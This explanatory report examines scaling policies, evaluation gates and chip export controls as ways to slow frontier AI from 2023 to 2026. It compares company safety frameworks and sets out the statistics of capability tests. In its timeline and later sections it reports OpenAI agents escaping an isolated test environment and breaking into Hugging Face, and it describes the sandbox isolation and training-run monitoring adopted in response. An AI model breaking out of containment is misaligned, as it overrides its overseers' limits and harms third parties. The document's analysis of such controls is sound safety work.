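# Scaling policies, evaluation gates and chip export controls as brakes on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

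## What are these three measures, and what would it mean for them to slow AI down?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Between 2023 and 2026, three kinds of measure had the potential to slow the building or spread of such models. Companies published scaling policies, which named dangerous abilities a future model might have and promised that certain protections would be ready before the company went further with it. Companies and some governments set up evaluation gates, which are tests or reviews that determine whether training, internal use or release may go ahead. The United States began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips abroad, chiefly to China, in October 2022.

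"Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power. Scaling policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

Scaling policies and evaluation gates overlap. A scaling policy needs gates because a company has to test a model to learn whether one of its promises now applies. But a gate can also exist without a scaling policy, as when a government agency examines a model before release. Chip controls depend on how powerful the chip is and who wants to buy it, and involve no test of a model.

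### Promises with a condition attached

Scaling policies are built from if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by one of the people who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives their form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them there. In the primer's worked example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model,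 or even keep it.

The X in such a promise is a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability (the primer's word is "tripwire"). The Y is a set of safeguards: filters against misuse, limits on who may use the model, and protection of the model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds them can run the model and can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, which is why the primer's example includes security as well as filters. Because any one safeguard may fail, developers increasingly layer them across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

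An evaluation gate likewise has two parts, a measurement and a rule about what follows from it. If a company tests a model and publishes the score but would have released the model regardless, it has an evaluation but no gate. It also matters who applies the rule. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, written on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance and would face no penalty for a breach beyond damage to its reputation.

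### How to measure a training run

Chip controls, and some of the thresholds in policies and laws, are based on training compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

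The raw count of operations becomes misleading over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines it as the increase in training compute that would have been needed to match a given performance if algorithms had not improved. If a developer uses five times as many FLOP as before, and better algorithms make each one three times as effective, effective compute has risen fifteenfold. The result depends on which measure of performance is chosen.

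How fast algorithms improve matters a great deal for governing AI through chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, and at the top of that range the same model would have needed only three chips in 2024. I would not read much into either end of the range, but a limit set in FLOP clearly becomes less effective over time, and nobody knows how quickly.

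### From chip to copy

Building a frontier model starts with buying hardware. A large training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Export controls restrict that purchase, before there is any model to test. They also affect later work, because developers need chips to run finished models for users and researchers need them to try out ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting chips may therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

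The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images and other data over weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues identify it as the stage most sensitive to policies on access to compute and data. An evaluation gate is hard to apply before pretraining because the model does not exist yet, so the developer can only test the previous one and guess. The developer can still decline to start. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from that month to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its users' intentions and human values. It also reports that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next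 frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

After pretraining, developers refine the model. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers. Developers typically alternate between training and testing at this stage, which makes it a natural place for a gate. Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of capability comes from this stage and from the extra computing power that models now use while answering. A limit based only on pretraining would miss both. One proposal would cap models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) raised the problem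 that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity that its developer measured after pretraining.

The company's own staff then usually get the model first. This internal deployment is easy to overlook, and a gate that applies only to public release does not cover it. Yet a model used internally may help build its successor, which may help build the one after that, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

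When people talk of holding a model back, most are thinking of the release stage. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. If it keeps the weights, it can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but publishing them permanently gives up most of that control.

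Others can also copy a model without its developer's consent. A thief may steal the weights, which is why scaling policies include security standards. A competitor may also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which doesn't require stealing the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite a case at the Chinese company DeepSeek in which fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's outputs reportedly cost about $10,000, though that figure excludes what the company had already spent on pretraining the model it fine-tuned. Chip controls cannot prevent either kind of copying, but they can limit how many chips the copier has to run the resulting model.

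### Four different effects

People say that a measure "slows AI" when they may mean any of four things.

None of the three measures promises to stop a capability, which would mean that nobody builds it. OpenAI's first framework came closest, since the company would not develop a model further if its risk remained above a set level after safeguards. Even then, development could resume if better safeguards brought the risk down to that level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general stop as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued instead for pacing, by which he meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. More broadly, pacing is any change in when a capability is trained, used inside a company or released.

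A delay means the same capability arrives later, and it can happen once or recur. If Anthropic starts one training run six weeks late and then works at its usual speed, every later model arrives six weeks late, but the gap never grows. A wait that recurs with each generation slows the pace of development. Amodei has suggested a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to develop the next. If, for illustration, a generation takes six months and no work on the next can begin without the new model's help, a 90-day wait would cut the pace by about a third, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait would cut it by about 7 percent. In practice, engineers would find other work to do during the wait, so the loss would be smaller.

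A delay at one company also doesn't delay the frontier unless its competitors are behind it or wait as well. Extra time is not worth much by itself either. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because that year's models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and that this has changed.

Narrowing access changes who gets a capability, or how much of it they get, but not when it arrives. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations for content about weapons of mass destruction. The public could use the model from the first day, and the filters were meant to withhold only a small class of answers. A developer can go much further and admit only customers it has vetted, but neither approach delays the next model.

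A measure can also slow one country relative to another. If the best Chinese model trails the best American one by six months, and chip controls stretch the gap to twelve, the most capable model in the world still arrives on the same day as before. That may be a complete success for someone worried about military advantage, but it doesn't help, at least not directly, if the worry is that the leading developer will lose control of its own system.

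These are easy to confuse. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 included at least three separate delays, namely a pause in release, a later start to training and the 14-day wait on internal use. Nolan's headline was about the pause in release, while her article dealt mainly with the later start to training. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, covered all three. Rojas added that the models already on sale would stay on sale.

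### Which of them anyone meant as a brake

Scaling policies did not set out to slow AI as such. The Carnegie primer presents if-then commitments as a way to prepare for grave risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology", and counts it a merit that people who think the dangers remote can sign up too, since they expect to pay for little beyond some tests. The logic fits in a line. If a model reaches the threshold on date *C*, and the safeguards are ready on date *S*, a policy that the company follows to the letter holds the model back by

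delay = max(0, *S* − *C*).

A policy may cause no delay because the company planned well and had its safeguards ready early, or because it set its threshold too high ever to reach. An outsider therefore cannot judge from the lack of delay alone whether the policy worked or was empty.

A gate's purpose depends on who sets it, and a gate that every model passes causes no delay beyond the time the tests take. Export controls are meant to slow a rival, but they can also affect the leaders' pace indirectly, because a company or country with a wide lead loses less by waiting. This probably best explains why *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for both slower frontier development and firm US export controls. The essay treats chip controls as a condition for slowing down rather than a means of doing it.

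### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricts exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **October 2023:** The Commerce Department tightens the chip limits.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies undertake, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
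- **May 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activates its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **2 August 2026:** The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act begin, on the date given in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a policy briefing.
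- **September 2026:** Amodei calls on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI drops the release of the successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after worse results in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Exame cites.
- **22 November 2026:** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes common limits on model capability; *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) records the support of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.
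- **30 November 2026:** Amodei announces that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models and moved its next pretraining run to January 2027.

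## How does a scaling policy tie a capability to a duty to hold back?

A company that promises to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready must still settle which dangers count, how to recognise a model that poses one, how early to test, how much protection is enough, and who decides. The published frameworks differ mostly in these details, and a company can tighten or loosen any of them without changing the wording of the promise.

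### From a feared event to a decision

A scaling policy starts with a threat model, which describes who could use the system to do harm, what harm they could do, and how. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such a harm, testers can measure it, the same harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category until 2025, when it decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria.

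The company derives a capability threshold from the threat model. For biological weapons, the main worry is a person who wants to do harm but lacks the skill, so the threshold is the point at which a model supplies enough of that skill. This is a judgement about uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, and it needs a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) uses the online resources of 2023. Without a fixed year, testers would compare each model with its already capable predecessors and might never find much uplift.

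Testers cannot stage the feared event, so they look for warning signs and set the alarm to go off early. The distance between the alarm and the real threshold is the safety buffer. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its policy, put numbers on it. Say a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of *E*. Anthropic aimed to set the alarm at *E*/6 and to test after every fourfold increase. In the worst case a model sits just under the alarm at one test, and by the next it has reached

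4 × *E*/6 ≈ 0.67 *E*.

That leaves room for effective compute to grow by another factor of 1.5 while the tests run. If a training run at constant speed had taken 60 days to reach that point, the developer would have another 30 days before it crossed the threshold. Had Anthropic tested only at every eightfold increase, the model could have crossed the threshold before the next test. The calculation assumes that danger rises smoothly with effective compute and that somebody knows *E*. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer a year later because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

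A company needs security against theft as soon as a model's weights exist, but it needs filters against misuse only once people start using the model. Whether a framework restrains training or only release therefore depends largely on which safeguards the company requires at each stage.

Finally, a person or group compares the test results with the threshold and the safeguards with the standard, then decides whether the company must hold back. At every company discussed here, that person or group works for the company. Somebody can also change the rules by amending the policy, accepting a temporary substitute for a safeguard, or lowering the standard because a rival has. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, and procedures for revising the policy among the features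 that company frameworks share.

### Anthropic's first version, September 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of danger, such as a model that gives information about biological weapons beyond what a search engine would, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2.

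Under Anthropic's policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A model also qualified if further work costing less than 1 percent of its original training cost could bring it to either threshold. Anthropic included this condition because a thief could probably train away a stolen model's refusals for less than that. It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

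Anthropic committed to pause scaling, or delay the release of new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This matters because a company is unlikely to pause if doing so would bankrupt it.

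Tests were due at each fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months, to catch improvements made after pretraining. If an alarm went off and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and investigate. What happened next depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, update the policy with the board's approval and resume.
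- If the model really was close to the next level, training would wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed it, staff would lock down the weights at once, and senior managers would consider deleting them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies.

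ASL-3 required security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before release, leading experts had to try to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and fail, after spending at least many dozens of hours on each subject. The deployment measures also covered use by Anthropic's own staff. The company would log and monitor their exchanges with the model and keep the records for at least 30 days.

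Changing the policy required a board vote after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. Anthropic expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

### The rebuilding of October 2024

The second version changed the meaning of "ASL" from a kind of model to a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when each set applied. Anthropic defined two thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for automating AI research. It put cyberattacks on a watch list without setting a threshold for them. The self-replication tasks no longer triggered ASL-3 and became a checkpoint that would prompt further testing.

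More importantly, the second version changed the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold, where under the first version it had asked whether the model had triggered a test written in advance. It had to show that it had mapped the likely threats, that its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills, and that its researchers could not draw those skills out even with the safety training removed. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve with further work. If it could not make the case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

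This made the policy stricter, since doubt now counted against the model. It also made compliance harder to check, because it is harder for an outsider to judge whether an argument was good enough than to see whether a model triggered a fixed test. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, together judged whether the argument was good enough, and sent their decision to the board and the Trust before going ahead with a release.

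A full assessment became due when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or six months' worth of later improvements had accumulated, since the last assessment. Anthropic said that the old three-month interval had pushed its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

When a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the two officials could approve a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers in one field or keeping the weights on an isolated network. Failing that, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if security was the problem. It expected to need such steps rarely. It also promised not to train any model at least as capable as that one until ASL-3 security was in place. Under a footnote, that security alone was enough for training to continue, even if missing filters held up a release.

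In 2023 Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". But in another footnote, in 2024, it wrote that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

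Version 3 replaced this text on 24 February 2026, and Longterm Wiki, which reproduces Anthropic's list of versions, describes it as a comprehensive rewrite.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its scores after safeguards were medium or lower, and would develop it further only if they were high or lower.

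In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels and redefined the others as levels of capability, which it judges before any safeguards. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI applies the levels to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity and to AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new agent from start to finish without human intervention.

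OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its framework also calls for stronger security during development, but does not forbid further training. In cybersecurity, the same condition applies to large-scale internal use, because a model that is good at breaking into systems might break out of OpenAI's own. A Critical rating restricts development itself, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In April 2025, the company had not yet determined what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had.

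OpenAI's top management appoints company leaders to the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he names, decides, and may accept any remaining risk and act without waiting for the group. The board can reverse the decision.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, argued that the framework was not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It also objected that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The first criticism is fair, though it also applies to Anthropic, whose policy aimed at "acceptable levels" of risk without giving a figure. The lack of a planned response to Critical capabilities became a practical problem in the summer of 2026.

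### What OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. Instead it applied the existing framework and described the required safeguards in the same post that announced the rating. This can satisfy the framework's text, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. It also means that OpenAI decided what the standard required when it already had a model that would have to meet it.

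OpenAI made most of its changes outside the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, describes stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It also describes a system that must monitor all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

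In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still writing a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

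OpenAI also expanded outside review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, offering them access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Sam Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its own. The assessors can examine and publish, but OpenAI has not said they can stop a training run or a release.

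The April 2025 framework nonetheless appears to have remained in force in December 2026, alongside these newer practices. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated Critical, to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

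### Google DeepMind, and how the model spread

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, are the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. Since September 2025 they have also covered the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. As at Anthropic, early-warning tests are meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches a level.

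Google DeepMind's framework applies mainly to release. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company writes a safety case, and one of its governance bodies must find it adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended this review to large-scale internal use, but only for the capability levels that concern AI research. The framework also recommends a level of security for model weights at each capability threshold, using a five-step scale from the research institute RAND. The basic weapons threshold calls for the second step, which is meant to stop professional attackers who strike opportunistically, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also covers organised cybercrime and corporate espionage. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

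By then the design had spread well beyond these three companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ahead of that meeting, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and pointed to the framework it had published in 2023. The commitments are voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could adopt a very weak policy and still comply.

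Meta's framework of February 2025 uses levels much like OpenAI's. Under it, Meta would keep a high-risk model inside the company and stop developing a critical one. xAI's framework of August 2025 sets numerical targets for release, such as a model answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted biological or chemical information.

The table compares the three main frameworks as written. Anthropic has since replaced its text with version 3, and Google DeepMind may have revised its framework after September 2025.

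| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Weapons of mass destruction; AI research. Cyber on a watch list | High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement | Critical capability levels in weapons, cyber, AI research and manipulation |
| **Training** | Stops at equal or greater capability until weight security is ready | Stops at Critical until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | No general rule to stop; security recommendations for the weights |
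| **Internal use** | Access controls and monitoring | Misalignment safeguards at High in cyber; safeguards in every field at Critical | Safety case for large-scale use, at AI research levels only |
| **Release** | Waits for safeguards and a follow-up assessment | Waits for safeguards from High upwards | Waits for an approved safety case |
| **Weight security** | Against most non-state attackers | List of required controls from High upwards, with outside audits | RAND level for each threshold |
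| **Outside review** | Roughly yearly check on procedure; expert comment | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Outside experts where the company thinks it appropriate |
| **Power to waive** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve substitutes; board amends | Chief executive accepts remaining risk; board may reverse | Company governance bodies; measures may depend on rivals |

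### One model under two frameworks

A developer might finish training a model that corrects novices' laboratory procedures better than a textbook does and scores just below the warning level the developer set in advance for automated biology tests. In a trial, some volunteers might get surprisingly far towards making a dangerous pathogen while others make no progress. Nobody could then say with confidence whether the model would help a novice succeed.

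Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the response to this uncertainty is fixed in advance. Because the company cannot show that the model is safely below the threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it and holds the release until ASL-3 safeguards are ready. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to the company. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper study, find on the whole of the evidence that the model is High, or note that the automated score stayed below the warning level and recommend no further action. OpenAI may well choose caution, as it did when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

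Suppose a larger trial shows that the novices plainly succeed. Both companies must then delay the release until their safeguards are ready. If the filters work but the weights are poorly protected, Anthropic must also stop training models of equal or greater capability, and must delete the weights if it cannot store them securely in the meantime. OpenAI also requires strong security at this point, but its framework does not specify what happens during development if that security is missing. If the weights are secure but the filters fail, both companies may continue training. Anthropic must then control and monitor its own employees' use of the model, while OpenAI's biological safeguards are required only before external release.

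A year later the developer has a stronger model that could help an expert design a pathogen as dangerous as the worst known. Under OpenAI's framework, which is the stricter of the two here, the model is Critical and development stops until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic had no weapons threshold above the one for novices. It could have continued training under ASL-3 security if it judged that sufficient, and would have assessed the model before release against thresholds it was still drafting. In March 2025 it filled part of this gap by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

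If a rival publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model without protection, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards once it has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done. It must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed a reduction, provided the company acknowledged the danger and lobbied for regulation, but it set no minimum level of protection relative to the rival. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have kept the model's restrictions in place despite the rival's release, except in an emergency grave enough to involve governments.

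## What do the tests behind the gates measure, and what can they rule out?

Developers rarely get a result as clear as novices plainly succeeding in a trial. They cannot stage the event they fear, so they test something safer that resembles it and argue from the result. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the test matches the danger, how hard the testers pushed the model, what they compared it with, and what score threshold they had set.

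### How testers build an evaluation

Testers call the substitute a proxy task. In biology, the easiest proxy to run is a set of written questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. A model can finish one quickly, but someone who knows the answers may still be unable to do the laboratory work. An uplift trial gets closer to the real task by measuring what people manage to do with a model's help. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model and judge how much it could contribute to a weapon. Anthropic used all three methods on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026.

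In cybersecurity, the proxy can be much closer to a real attack, because testers can build a computer network and let the model attack it. The simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range simulates a whole network, and the model has to chain many such steps.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance. A developer that tests only the version it sells may learn little more than how well that version refuses harmful requests. Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing the model and its tests, reports that the company tested several versions saved during training. Some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous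 work, and Anthropic counted the highest score that any of them reached. Testers also decide which tools the model gets and how many tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes) it may use. A larger token allowance lets the model keep trying for longer.

A score means little without a human baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 0.574 against an expert baseline of 0.221, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk tests in the model's system card. In cybersecurity, the usual baseline is the time an expert would need to complete the same task.

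Finally, someone has to choose a pass mark for each test. On two longer virology tasks the mark was 0.80, and Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. Yet people who used the same model to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, down from 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and none produced a complete protocol. On this evidence, a developer that treated 0.80 as proof of danger would have been wrong, or at least premature.

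### Thirty failures in a row

A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and token limit used in the test. A more patient attacker might do better, and so might the same model after a few more weeks of training.

Chance adds to the difficulty. Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 30 straight failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time comes from

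(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.095.

A model that succeeds almost one time in ten could still fail 30 attempts in a row. If a model has a 10 percent success rate, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. That may be feasible for a short automated test, but hardly for an exercise with teams of scientists. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers use the model as skilfully as an attacker would. If they use it less skilfully, more attempts will not make up for that.

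Testers can partly avoid the problem by choosing a proxy that is easier than the dangerous task, or a necessary part of it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through the work, so a clear failure is reassuring. A pass is much less informative because the real task is harder, so these tests can rule out a danger only while models keep failing them.

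### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of whether a model's written knowledge gives people practical help took place in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, work in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

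Participants received goals but no instructions. The three central tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together these stand in for reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately.

Four of the 77 people with a model completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6 percent). These nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with a model and 18.8 percent without one, or about 31 and 14 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or raised them more than two and a half times.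 The researchers later calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of people with a model succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, but with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished.

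The models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because much of the skill is learned by watching. These results are good evidence that a model's high score on written questions overstates what a beginner can do in the lab with its help.

But the participants were also beginners at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with a model never showed it a picture of their work. Better elicitation might have helped them, although the people who used the models most did no better at cell culture than the rest. The models were also well over a year old by December 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, which gates are meant to catch.

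### Experts with a newer model

By then Anthropic had moved on from whether a model could help with known chemical and biological weapons, its CB-1 threshold, to the harder question of whether one could help with novel weapons, its CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A trial with novices provides little evidence about CB-2, where the worry is that a model could replace scarce expertise.

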